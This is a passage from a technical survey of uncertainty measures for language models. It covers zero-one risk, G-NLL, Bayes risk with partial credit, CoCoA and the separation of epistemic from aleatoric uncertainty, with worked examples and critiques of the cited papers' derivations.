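| Brier score, summed over the years | A probability for every year | 0.54 |
| Zero-one loss | One year | 0.40 |

The Brier value is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. This is the probability that two sampled answers disagree, which the graph score U_Deg is meant to estimate.

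The choice of loss can change which of two questions is more uncertain. If a model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two answers to the first question, the zero-one risk is 0.40 and the entropy is 0.67. If it gives 0.65 to one answer to the second question and 0.05 to each of seven others, the zero-one risk is lower, at 0.35, but the entropy is higher, at 1.33. Zero-one loss suits a user who will act on a single answer and doesn't care how the remaining probability is divided.

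### Maximum sequence probability and G-NLL

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) uses this scheme to justify maximum sequence probability, which earlier work had used as a baseline without deriving it. The paper averages the penalty from a proper scoring rule over answers drawn from the model. The log score gives predictive entropy, or semantic entropy if the outcomes are meanings. The zero-one score gives 1 − p\*, where p\* is the probability of the most probable text.

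The paper reaches the correct result through a faulty derivation. It defines the zero-one score as 1 − p(y) if the sampled answer y is the most probable one, and as 0 otherwise. The model produces its most probable answer only a fraction p\* of the time, so this score averages p\*(1 − p\*). For p\* = 0.6 that is 0.24 instead of 0.40, and p\* = 0.4 also gives 0.24. The appendix omits the factor p\* because it treats the most probable answer as the only one that could be drawn. It also swaps the results for the given model and an alternative model. The printed rule isn't proper, because a forecaster who puts all the probability on any one answer always gets a penalty of 0. The derivation works with the standard zero-one loss, which is 1 when the sampled answer differs from the forecast's most probable answer and 0 otherwise, and therefore averages 1 − p\*.

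Like earlier users of the score, Aichberger and colleagues substitute the greedy answer for the most probable text. They also take the logarithm:

G-NLL = −Σ ln max M(token | x, earlier tokens), summed over the positions in the answer.

G-NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one, the greedy text has probability 0.3 and the most probable text has probability 0.4. G-NLL is then 1.20, while the value for the most probable text is 0.92. Missing the most probable text can only make G-NLL too high, never too low.

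The derivation determines which answer to score, and it rules out length normalisation because 1 − p\* contains the probability of the whole text. Both choices had previously been made by habit.

Aichberger and colleagues also argue that p\* is easier to estimate than entropy. Suppose the texts whose log-probability is within ε of the maximum have a total probability of P. Then ln(1/δ)/P samples are enough to find one of them with probability 1 − δ. If P is 0.4, eight samples are enough for 95% probability. Estimating entropy to within ε with the same probability takes up to (b − a)² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, where b − a is the range of the log-probabilities. For a range of 20 nats and an ε of 0.5, about 3,000 samples suffice. This is a worst-case figure, so real distributions may need far fewer. The advantage of p\* also shrinks for long texts, where P might be 0.001 and p\* would also need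 about 3,000 samples by this formula. In a simulation with four-token texts and a vocabulary of 20, small enough to compute the true values, greedy decoding usually came close to the maximum, while entropy estimates from several samples still varied widely.

### How well G-NLL predicts errors

The main experiments used trivia questions, questions that people had typed into Google, and elementary arithmetic problems. Six models from the Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba series answered each question twice, once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. A Llama model graded all the answers, and a word-overlap rule also graded the short ones, giving 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method. The entropy scores used ten samples per question, drawn at a temperature tuned on held-out questions.

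| Score | Samples per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 0.677 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.690 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 10 | 0.703 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 0.707 |
| G-NLL | 1 | 0.721 |

G-NLL was ahead in 13 of the 18 combinations. It led in ten of the twelve with short answers but only three of the six with full sentences. It trailed in all three combinations that involved the instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, the largest chat model in the test. When that model answered in full sentences, G-NLL's AUROC was 0.562, against 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy.

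These results are good evidence for using G-NLL as a baseline that needs little compute. They are weaker evidence for its derivation, because entropy is also a lowest expected loss. Both measures follow from a scoring rule, so that cannot explain why G-NLL would beat entropy. More likely reasons are that the graders marked a single answer right or wrong, as zero-one loss does, and that an entropy estimate from ten samples is noisy.

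In an experiment that bears more directly on the theory, the researchers replaced the greedy text on the trivia questions with either a randomly sampled text or the result of beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and so tends to find more probable ones. AUROC was lowest with random samples, higher with greedy decoding and slightly higher still with beam search. The result for random samples is hard to interpret, because the graded answer was always the greedy one and a random sample is often a different answer. The small gain from beam search is better evidence, because it comes from a closer approximation to p\*.

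### What the zero-one derivation leaves open

Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. The forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.01, 0) for the three years both give 1912 the highest probability, so they have the same expected zero-one loss whatever the truth is. A model can therefore minimize this loss even when its top probability is far from its accuracy. 1 − p\* is the chance of error only if the model's probabilities are right, and zero-one loss does not measure whether they are.

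The quantity is also defined over strings rather than meanings. For the question about Australia's capital, the zero-one risk is 0.64 for the string "Canberra" but 0.40 for its meaning, which includes the longer wording. Full sentences allow more paraphrases than short phrases do, which is consistent with the weaker results for sentences. Aichberger and colleagues define a version for meanings, the maximum cluster probability, but leave its study to later work. Estimating it takes several samples, so it would no longer need less computation than semantic entropy.

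The most probable text may be a poor choice. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* that searching for it has caused problems in practice, partly because a text's probability may not match its usefulness.

Taking the logarithm keeps the order of the questions, so AUROC is unaffected, but it changes the scale. For p\* = 0.01 and p\* = 0.001, the expected losses are nearly the same, 0.99 and 0.999, while the logarithmic values are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic value is no longer an expected loss, and no other choice of loss would make it one. A lowest expected loss can never be lower for a mixture of distributions than the average for its parts, because someone who does not know which distribution applies cannot choose better answers than someone who does. The value −ln p\* breaks this rule when, for example, one distribution gives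 two answers 0.5 each and another gives the first answer all the probability. Their values are 0.69 and 0, with an average of 0.35, but mixing them equally gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and −ln 0.75 is only 0.29.

### Bayes risk with partial credit

The problem with paraphrases comes from the loss, so a different loss can remove it. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, start from a similarity measure S(a, y), which gives the user's utility from answer a when y is a correct response. If S runs from 0 to 1, the loss can be 1 − S, and the uncertainty is

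U(x) = min Σ M(y | x) [1 − S(a, y)], over the candidate answers a.

If S is 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, this measure is one minus the probability of the largest semantic class.

Wang and Holmes argue that sameness of meaning is often the wrong criterion for comparing responses. A model may give the same answer every time but support it with different facts. Few of its responses then entail one another, and semantic entropy is as high as if the answer also changed each time. A similarity measure that compares only the answers avoids this.

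Partial credit makes a large difference in the example with the three years. Suppose 1912 and 1913 earn 0.8 credit for each other, while 1950 earns no credit for either.

| Answer given | Model's probability | Expected loss if only the exact year counts | Expected loss with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1913 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1950 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For 1912, the new value is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.16. The uncertainty drops from 0.40 to 0.16 although the model and its probabilities are the same.

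Partial credit can also change the best answer. If the probabilities were 0.40 for 1950, 0.35 for 1912 and 0.25 for 1913, the best answer under zero-one loss would be 1950, with a risk of 0.60. With partial credit, 1912 would be better, with a risk of 0.45. Translation researchers have long chosen outputs by expected loss or utility, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. In practice, they sample a set of texts, use it to estimate each candidate's expected utility, and return the candidate with the highest estimate.

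The right measure of uncertainty therefore depends on how the system picks its answer. In the question about Australia, the sampled meanings have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A system that returns the most common meaning has an expected loss of 0.40, while one that returns a random sample has an expected loss of 0.54, the value of U_Deg. Earlier work tried many ways of combining similarities, and Wang and Holmes count it as an advantage that decision theory selects one. This holds once S, the candidate answers and the model's distribution are fixed. The temperature and the prompt still affect M, and decision theory provides no rule for setting them.

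### Calibration of an expected loss

A Bayes risk of 0.16 is a prediction about the loss that the user will actually incur, so one can check it. The ordinary definition of calibration compares the model's probability for each exact response with the true frequency of that response. For free text this is too demanding, since a model that is merely wordier than the reference answers fails it. Wang and Holmes require agreement only about similarity. For every group of questions, every candidate answer a and every value s,

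average of M(S(a, y) = s | x) over the group = average of P(S(a, y) = s | x) over the group,

where P is the true distribution of responses. If the model's distribution implies that an answer will earn 0.8 credit on 30% of the questions in a group, it has to earn that credit on 30% of them. With S equal to 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise, and every string allowed as a candidate, the condition becomes the ordinary one.

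It follows that expected and actual losses agree on average. Let f(u) be the average actual loss on questions whose Bayes risk is u. The generalised expected calibration error is

ECE = average of |f(U(x)) − U(x)| over the questions,

which evaluators estimate by sorting questions into bins, as for the ordinary ECE. Zero-one loss gives the ordinary ECE back. The model is overconfident where f(u) is greater than u, meaning that answers turn out worse than expected. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which would be correct for a utility.)

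This version needs no binary label of right or wrong, so it suits translations and summaries. But an error of zero is weaker than the full condition. In the example, the expected loss of 0.16 comes from a 30% chance of a near miss and a 10% chance of a complete miss. If 80% of the answers in such a group were near misses and none were complete misses, the average loss would also be 0.16, and the generalised ECE would not reflect the difference.

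### The question-answering and translation experiments

Wang and Holmes drew 1,000 questions from each of five question-answering sets and tested versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. They estimated each Bayes risk from ten samples at temperature 1. For the utility, they used GPT-4o-mini's rating of how consistent two answers to a question were. They took a single random sample as the system's own answer, so they did not need to search for the answer with the lowest risk.

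The Bayes risk generally had a lower calibration error than P(True) or a stated confidence, except on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common human falsehoods. The method would be expected to fail there because a model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it in every sample. All the measures were overconfident on some questions with low uncertainty. The comparison somewhat favoured the Bayes risk, because it was the only measure computed with the utility the researchers used to grade the answers.

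The choice of loss also affected a conclusion about instruction tuning. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that instruction tuning raised the calibration error of a Llama model's token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2 on three question sets. Wang and Holmes compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning and found that the calibration of its Bayes risk worsened much less, except on TruthfulQA. The calibration of a Gemma 2 model often improved. The two studies used different models, so the loss may not explain the whole difference, but tuning can change how a model words its answers without changing how often they are right.

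In the translation experiments, the models translated 500 English sentences into Tamil and 500 into Kurdish. The utility was chrF, a score for overlapping character sequences. For each sentence, the researchers drew 16 translations, used eight as candidates and estimated the candidates' expected utility from the other eight. The generalised ECE of Gemini 1.5 Pro was 0.25 for Tamil and 0.36 for Kurdish. The paper's averages for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are inconsistent. They are 0.10 and 0.08 respectively in the main text but 0.03 and 0.04 in the appendix, all far below Gemini's values.

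The researchers then asked which sentences should go to a more expensive prompt with 128 example translations instead of four. Choosing the sentences with the highest Bayes risk was not always better than choosing at random, but a separate measure of reducible uncertainty beat random choice for the two GPT models. A sentence with many good translations has a high Bayes risk under chrF because the translations share few character sequences, and adding examples to the prompt doesn't change that. The decision depended on how much the loss would fall, so this result was not a failure of Bayes risk as an estimate of expected loss.

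### When the model is a poor stand-in for the truth

Every result in this section relies on using M in place of the truth. Wang and Holmes concede that their measure may do no better than heuristics on practical tasks, especially if the model is badly calibrated. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a Bayes risk of zero under any loss that is zero for a correct answer. Changing the utility cannot help, because the samples contain no alternatives to compare.

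Daheim and Gurevych (2026) report a milder case in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*. They asked Qwen3-14B to predict the score that a reviewer would give a scientific paper, without showing it examples. The model gave one score a probability close to 1, although human reviewers often disagree. The Bayes risk of that prediction would be close to zero for any sensible measure of distance between scores.

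Daheim and colleagues observe that few papers on minimum Bayes risk decoding have examined the assumption that the model M is a good substitute for the true distribution. They replace M with an average over several models, whose parameters come from an approximate distribution over the settings that fit the training data. The expected loss then rises where the models disagree, and the researchers use it to decide when to withhold an answer. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all the models share.

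### Who chooses the utility

Whoever will use the answer should choose between 0.40 and 0.16 in the example with the years. An archivist filing a document may need the exact year, while someone who wants to know the period can accept an error of one year. If withholding an answer incurs a loss of 0.25, the archivist's system should withhold its answer, since 0.40 is larger, and the other person's system should answer, since 0.16 is smaller.

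Daheim and Gurevych want practitioners to set the criteria themselves. In their two tasks, the utility might reward tutoring replies that fit a sound teaching strategy, or reviews that agree with a likely score. They warn that a decision that is best under one utility is not guaranteed to be good under another, and that optimising an automatic metric can exploit the metric's flaws. They also find that a utility that compares two whole texts is often hard to define.

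Researchers usually choose an available similarity model as the utility. For question answering, Wang and Holmes used GPT-4o-mini's judgement. GPT-4o-mini rated both the samples against each other and the answers against the references, so a generalised ECE of zero would mean that the model being evaluated predicts GPT-4o-mini's ratings accurately. Those ratings may not reflect how much an error matters to a user. A general similarity model might well rate "1912" and "1913" as nearly identical, which would be wrong for the archivist.

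A derived measure is a defined quantity relative to a stated loss. Risks of 0.16 for two systems can be compared only if both were computed with the same utility.

### CoCoA

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, apply the language of Bayes risk to a score that combines the model's confidence in an answer with the answer's similarity to other samples. They start from two quantities that do follow from a loss. Zero-one loss gives 1 − M(a | x). A loss of one minus similarity gives the average dissimilarity between the answer and m sampled answers,

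U_cons(a) = (1/m) Σ [1 − s(a, aᵢ)].

CoCoA multiplies this by a term u(a), which can be 1 − M(a | x), the negative log-probability or perplexity, among others:

U_CoCoA(a) = u(a) × U_cons(a).

For the answer 1912 with partial credit, the product is 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064 if u is one minus the probability, and 0.51 × 0.16 = 0.082 if u is the negative logarithm of the probability.

Vashurin and colleagues present the product as a Bayes risk by defining the loss as u(a) × [1 − s(a, y)]. Averaging this loss over y gives the formula, but the loss now contains the model's own probability for the answer. The loss for answering 1912 when the truth is 1950 therefore depends on how probable the model made 1912, whereas the harm to a user from that error does not. If a loss may contain such terms, the framework excludes no score, because any score g(a) is the expected value of a "loss" that equals g(a)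 whatever the truth is.

With exact matching and u equal to one minus the probability, CoCoA's product is (1 − M(a | x))², the square of the zero-one risk. For p\* of 0.5 and 1, the squares are 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125. The equal mixture has p\* = 0.75 and a square of 0.0625, which is below that average. The product fails the same mixture test as −ln p\*, so no loss fixed independently of the model can produce it. Bayes risk motivates CoCoA's two factors, but their product does not follow from it. This reading is consistent with the paper's checklist, which includes the statement "we do not make any formal theoretical statements in this work."

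Vashurin and colleagues chose to multiply the two terms on empirical grounds. They also tried adding them, and the sum can be written as an expected loss in the same way, but it performed worse. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain ones, up to half of them. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 matches a perfect ranking. The table gives results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with the greedy answer graded.

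| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Dissimilarity to samples, U_cons | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

The product also outperformed its two parts with Mistral and Falcon models. This advantage was less consistent when the graded answer was the most probable of several samples. In that setting, U_cons alone scored 0.535 on question answering with Llama. Combining it with sequence probability lowered the score to 0.484, although combining it with perplexity raised it to 0.571. The best similarity function also differed between tasks. Vashurin and colleagues compared these options by how well they ranked answers, which is a sensible way to tune a heuristic that correlates with errors but does not measure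 how much an error harms anyone.

CoCoA Light, a version that needs less computation, trains a small network to predict U_cons from the model's hidden states, so the model has to generate only the greedy answer for a new question. Training uses sampled answers but doesn't require knowing the correct ones. On question answering with Llama, CoCoA Light scored 0.449, almost the same as the full method.

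The product has no natural scale. To use it as a confidence, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) clips the raw values and normalises them across the dataset. An answer's confidence therefore depends on which other questions are in the dataset.

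## Measures derived to separate ignorance from ambiguity

A model can have a zero-one risk of 0.5 because the outcome is a coin toss, or because the answer is settled but the model does not know which of two candidates is correct. More information can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, so researchers have derived measures of it alone.

### The Bayesian decomposition

The oldest of these measures is the Bayesian one, the mutual information between the answer and the model's weights. Each plausible setting θ of the weights has a posterior probability, meaning its probability given the training data, and its own answer distribution M_θ. The weighted average of these distributions is the overall prediction M̄, and its entropy splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

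H(M̄) = average of H(M_θ) + I(answer; θ).

The average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew the right setting. The mutual information I equals the average KL divergence of the individual distributions from M̄. The table shows three pairs of equally plausible models answering a yes-or-no question, with entropies in nats.

| Probability of "yes" | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
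|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Nobody can compute the posterior for a large language model, because that would mean evaluating how well every combination of its billions of weights fits the training data. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a few networks trained from different random starting weights. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the compute needed for training usually limits ensembles to between five and ten members. For a large language model, each member would take another full training run. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) finds no tractable estimator of the mutual information for models of this size and uses an approximation based on variance.

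Even an exact posterior would settle on the truth only if the model family contains it, and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is often impossible to test. In a small demonstration in *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) fitted an ensemble to plentiful data from a curve with both slow and rapid variation. The ensemble's members missed the rapid variation in the same way, so they agreed with each other and the estimated uncertainty was low where they were wrong.

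### Examples that the model generates for itself

Wang and Holmes leave the weights alone. They study in-context learning, where the prompt contains solved examples before the new question, and estimate how much the expected loss would fall if the prompt contained more of them. The user picks the extra questions, and the model generates the answers. The measure is

EU = min R(a | prompt) − average of min R(a | prompt and generated examples),

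where R is again the expected loss and the average is over many sets of generated examples. It cannot be negative, because one can always ignore the extra examples.

Suppose the examples in the prompt fit two rules equally well. The answer to the new question is "yes" 90% of the time under the first rule and 10% of the time under the second, so the zero-one risk is 0.5. If the model answers "yes" and adds this answer to the prompt, a Bayesian would raise the probability of the first rule to 0.9. The probability of another "yes" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By symmetry, a "no" has the same effect, so the risk drops to 0.18 and the measure is the difference, 0.32.

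Unlimited examples would identify the rule, reducing the risk to 0.10 and raising the measure to 0.40. A finite number of examples therefore gives a lower bound on that limit. Under log loss, the measure is 0.22 nats with one example and approaches the mutual information, 0.37 nats, as examples are added. If the model already assigned all its probability to the outcome being a coin toss, extra examples would not change its predictions and the measure would be zero.

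The unknown θ in this derivation is the rule behind the examples, since the weights never change. The derivation assumes that the model updates on examples as a Bayesian would, treating them as independent draws given the rule. Wang and Holmes cite a test by Falck and colleagues that supported this assumption on synthetic numerical data when few examples were generated. The generated answers add no new facts, so the measure is zero for a model that puts all its probability on a false answer.

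### Repeating an answer in the prompt

Iterative prompting, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts an answer into the prompt and tests whether this changes the next answer to the same question. The method assumes that correct answers drawn separately from the true distribution P are independent. Let J be the model's joint distribution over a first and a second answer, with J₁ and J₂ the distributions of each answer alone. Then

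KL(J‖P×P) = I(first answer; second answer) + KL(J₁‖P) + KL(J₂‖P).

KL divergence is never negative, so the mutual information between the two answers is a lower bound on the gap between the model's pairs and true pairs. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.82 when "yes" is added to the prompt, and the same holds for "no", the gap is at least 0.22 nats. There can still be a gap when the mutual information is zero, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer gives independent answers.

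A large value can also mislead. Language models often repeat text from their prompts, so a model that gives the right distribution for a first answer might still copy whatever answer its prompt contains. Its distribution over pairs would then be wrong, as the bound implies, but the copying would not be evidence that the model lacks knowledge about the subject.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues make the dependence between answers part of the training. Their data contain two independent answers to each question, and the model learns to predict the first from the question and the second from the question plus the first. If the model already knows the true distribution, the first answer does not help it predict the second. The measure for an answer a is

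V(a) = M(a | x) × [M(a | x, a) − M(a | x)],

where M(a | x, a) is the probability of a after the model has seen a once.

A model that cannot tell whether a coin lands heads 90% or 10% of the time should predict heads with probability 0.5. After seeing one head, it should predict heads with probability 0.82, so V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This equals 0.4², the squared distance between the initial prediction and either possible true probability. V is zero for a coin the model knows to be fair.

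Johnson and colleagues prove that this match holds whenever the model is calibrated at predicting pairs. V then equals the average squared error of the model's probabilities over the questions it treats alike, and at least 95% of those questions have a true probability within √(V/0.05) of the prediction. This limit is 0.10 when V is 0.0005, but it exceeds 1 when V is 0.16 and so guarantees nothing.

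More than 50 people had labelled each test image, so the share choosing each label could serve as the true distribution. A harder version of the test added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares estimated and actual squared error, summed over classes, for an ensemble and for the better of two paired models.

| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
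|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Paired predictions | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed the same while its actual error nearly tripled. This test compares the estimate with the quantity it is supposed to equal, which an AUROC does not do.

There is less evidence for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a language model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". They scored each statement by C = M(a | x) / M(a | x, a). For a calibrated model, 1 − C is an upper limit on the rate of statements that the true distribution would never produce. The observed rate was generally slightly below this limit. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached about 10,000, mostly after malformed statements. Calibration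 over all pairs of texts is hard to achieve even for simple statements about digits.

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from a variance to a whole mixture of distributions. In their example, a model predicts from an X-ray that a patient has a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every such scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish them. With one label per scan, half the labels are "yes" in both situations. Labels from two independent doctors can separate the situations, because the doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

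A model is higher-order calibrated if the mixture it predicts matches the mixture of true distributions among all cases that receive the same prediction. Its aleatoric estimate is then correct on average over those cases. Two labels per case are enough for this if uncertainty is measured by the Brier score. With the two coins above, two tosses of the same coin disagree 18% of the time, and 0.18 is also the average of 2p(1 − p), the Brier version of aleatoric uncertainty. Recovering the whole mixture takes more labels, and for two outcomes the error bound shrinks only as 1/√k with k labels per case.

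The guarantee needs no assumption about the form of the true distribution, but it requires independent labels from it. Ahdritz and colleagues concede that some outcomes, such as a patient's recovery, happen only once. Web text also seldom contains several independent answers to exactly the same prompt. A larger model can supply as many answers as needed, but the smaller model then learns to estimate its distance from the larger model rather than from the true distribution. If experts share a misconception, a model that reproduces it perfectly has no epistemic uncertainty by this definition.

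### Evidence from axioms

Without a true distribution to compare with, one can defend a measure by listing the properties any sensible measure should have and proving that it has them. Wimmer and colleagues give six such axioms, which apply to beliefs about an unknown distribution. For a yes-or-no question, that distribution is given by a single probability p. The table shows which axioms hold for total entropy, average entropy (as aleatoric uncertainty) and mutual information (as epistemic uncertainty). Some of its verdicts differ from those in the paper.

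| Axiom | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No measure is negative | Holds |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero if only one p is plausible | Holds |
| Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest if every p is equally plausible | Fails for mutual information |
| Epistemic and total uncertainty rise if beliefs spread out around the same average | Holds for mutual information; total entropy stays the same |
| Aleatoric and total uncertainty rise if beliefs shift toward an even split | Can fail for average entropy |
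| Epistemic uncertainty stays the same if beliefs shift without changing shape | Fails for mutual information |

A learner that considers every p between 0 and 1 equally plausible has a mutual information of 0.19 nats, while one that has narrowed the possibilities to p = 0 and p = 1 has 0.69 nats. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the second learner knows more, and that mutual information therefore measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

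For the last axiom, compare beliefs split between 0.4 and 0.6 with beliefs split between 0 and 0.2. The distance is the same, but mutual information is 0.02 nats for the first pair and 0.07 for the second. Log loss treats a change near zero as more serious than one near a half. (The paper's own example uses two intervals of equal width and prints 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The exact values are 0.039 and 0.043, so the violation there is slight.)

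The paper also mistakenly states that mutual information violates the axiom about spreading beliefs. Its example moves from beliefs split between 0.45 and 0.95 to uniform beliefs. This changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information still rises, from 0.17 to 0.19 nats. When the average stays the same, total entropy does too, and average entropy cannot rise because entropy is concave. Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy, so it cannot fall.

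Average entropy can break an axiom, although Wimmer and colleagues don't prove this when they criticise it. If three equally plausible models give "yes" probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.95, adding 0.05 to each brings their average to exactly 0.5. Average entropy nevertheless falls from 0.40 to 0.37 nats, because the third model becomes certain. Wimmer and colleagues object instead that the estimate depends on what the learner believes. A completely ignorant learner estimates aleatoric uncertainty at 0.5 nats, although the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.69. In three of four cases in their image experiments, the estimate fell as training data increased, although the images were no less ambiguous.

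Two of the axioms contradict each other in their strict form. One requires epistemic uncertainty to rise when beliefs become more spread out around the same average, and the other requires it to be highest for uniform beliefs. But uniform beliefs about a probability p can be spread out further by moving each p to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.5. Wimmer and colleagues also offer a weak form that allows ties, under which the uniform beliefs and the more spread-out ones would have to score the same.

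Later papers changed the measures, the axioms or both. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) replaces entropy with variance, which stays the same when the whole distribution of beliefs shifts. Variance is still higher for beliefs split between 0 and 1 (0.25) than for uniform beliefs (0.083), and the paper acknowledges that the axiom favouring uniform beliefs is controversial. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) represents beliefs as a set of distributions with no probabilities attached. A set that contains 0 and 1 must also contain everything in between, so the two learners above have the same set. Epistemic uncertainty is the width of the set, and aleatoric uncertainty is a range of values. Neither is defined as the remainder after subtracting the other, and the paper criticises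 measures defined that way because the remainder has no meaning of its own.

### Should epistemic uncertainty depend on being right?

In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should not be based on the remaining error. If two people hold equally firm beliefs and only one is correct, a measure based on that error gives them different values even though they are equally certain. QUEST instead uses the volume of the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the learner's belief, so both people get the same value. It applies to continuous quantities, not to text.

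Of QUEST's measures, only total uncertainty depends on the true distribution. It grows with the mismatch between that distribution and the predicted one, so it can fall when an overconfident learner becomes less sure. This violates the axiom about spreading beliefs. Goring and colleagues reject the axiom for total uncertainty because enforcing it would reward miscalibration. Computing total uncertainty requires the true distribution, which they supply in their main experiments.

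The QUEST paper also calls earlier work circular, because that work ranked distributions by variance and then proved that variance respects the ranking. A similar objection could be made against the paper's own ranking, which compares the volumes of the regions where the density exceeds each threshold, because QUEST is built from the same volumes. The paper replies that equal rank can be restated as equal divergence from a uniform distribution, which is a more widely accepted notion of spread. This makes the ranking less arbitrary, but it is still a choice that favours volume.

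### Three properties for generated text

*Shapley Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes properties that a measure of the total uncertainty in a set of sampled answers should have. Replacing an answer with a duplicate of the one that contributes least uncertainty should not raise the total. Replacing an answer with one unrelated to all the others should not lower it. If a new answer contributes more uncertainty than an old one when combined with every subset of the remaining answers, replacing the old answer with the new one should raise the total.

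The paper's measure treats the answers as correlated Gaussian variables, with correlations based on an entailment model, and starts from their joint entropy. That entropy falls toward minus infinity when two answers are nearly identical. To prevent this, the paper gives each answer a Shapley value, its average contribution to the joint entropy over all orders of adding the answers, and sums these values. But Shapley values always add up to the value of the whole set, so by the printed formulas the sum equals the joint entropy.

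In practice, a scaling factor prevents the problem. With the default settings, the correlation between two answers is always between 0.30 and 0.50, whether the answers are identical or unrelated. The first two properties apply only to correlations of exactly 1 and 0, so they never apply with these settings. None of the three properties separates ignorance from ambiguity, because they concern only how varied the answers are.

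### What axioms can establish

Checking a measure against axioms can reveal behaviour that a user would not want, such as an aleatoric estimate that rises and falls with the learner's ignorance. Satisfying the axioms is weaker evidence about a measure's quality, because all of Wimmer and colleagues' axioms take the learner's beliefs as given, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. The axioms also don't determine the scale. If an epistemic measure satisfies the axioms that apply to it, so does its square, because squaring preserves zero, ties and order, so a value of 0.1 could equally well have been 0.01. A loss function or a comparison with true distributions, as in the experiment with paired labels, can determine the scale.

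### The dispute over the two-way division

*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the problem is the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It lists seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions. The learner who has narrowed p to 0 or 1 has maximum epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between plausible models, and almost none if it means the number of models that remain plausible. If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't include enough information to determine it.

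Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If a straight line is fitted to curved data, more data won't remove the error, so some researchers call it aleatoric. Others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it. Language model researchers also classify unclear prompts differently. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) lists unclear goals in a prompt as a source of epistemic uncertainty, while Kang and colleagues count ambiguous phrasing as aleatoric.

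Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is weaker support than the conflicting definitions, because different quantities can rise together, for instance if unusual images are also blurry, and poor estimators can mix them up. Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate the objection about estimators and cite a proof that even in a linear model the two kinds do not simply add up. The experiment with paired labels suggests that separation is possible with the right data, since its epistemic estimates came close to a measurable target.

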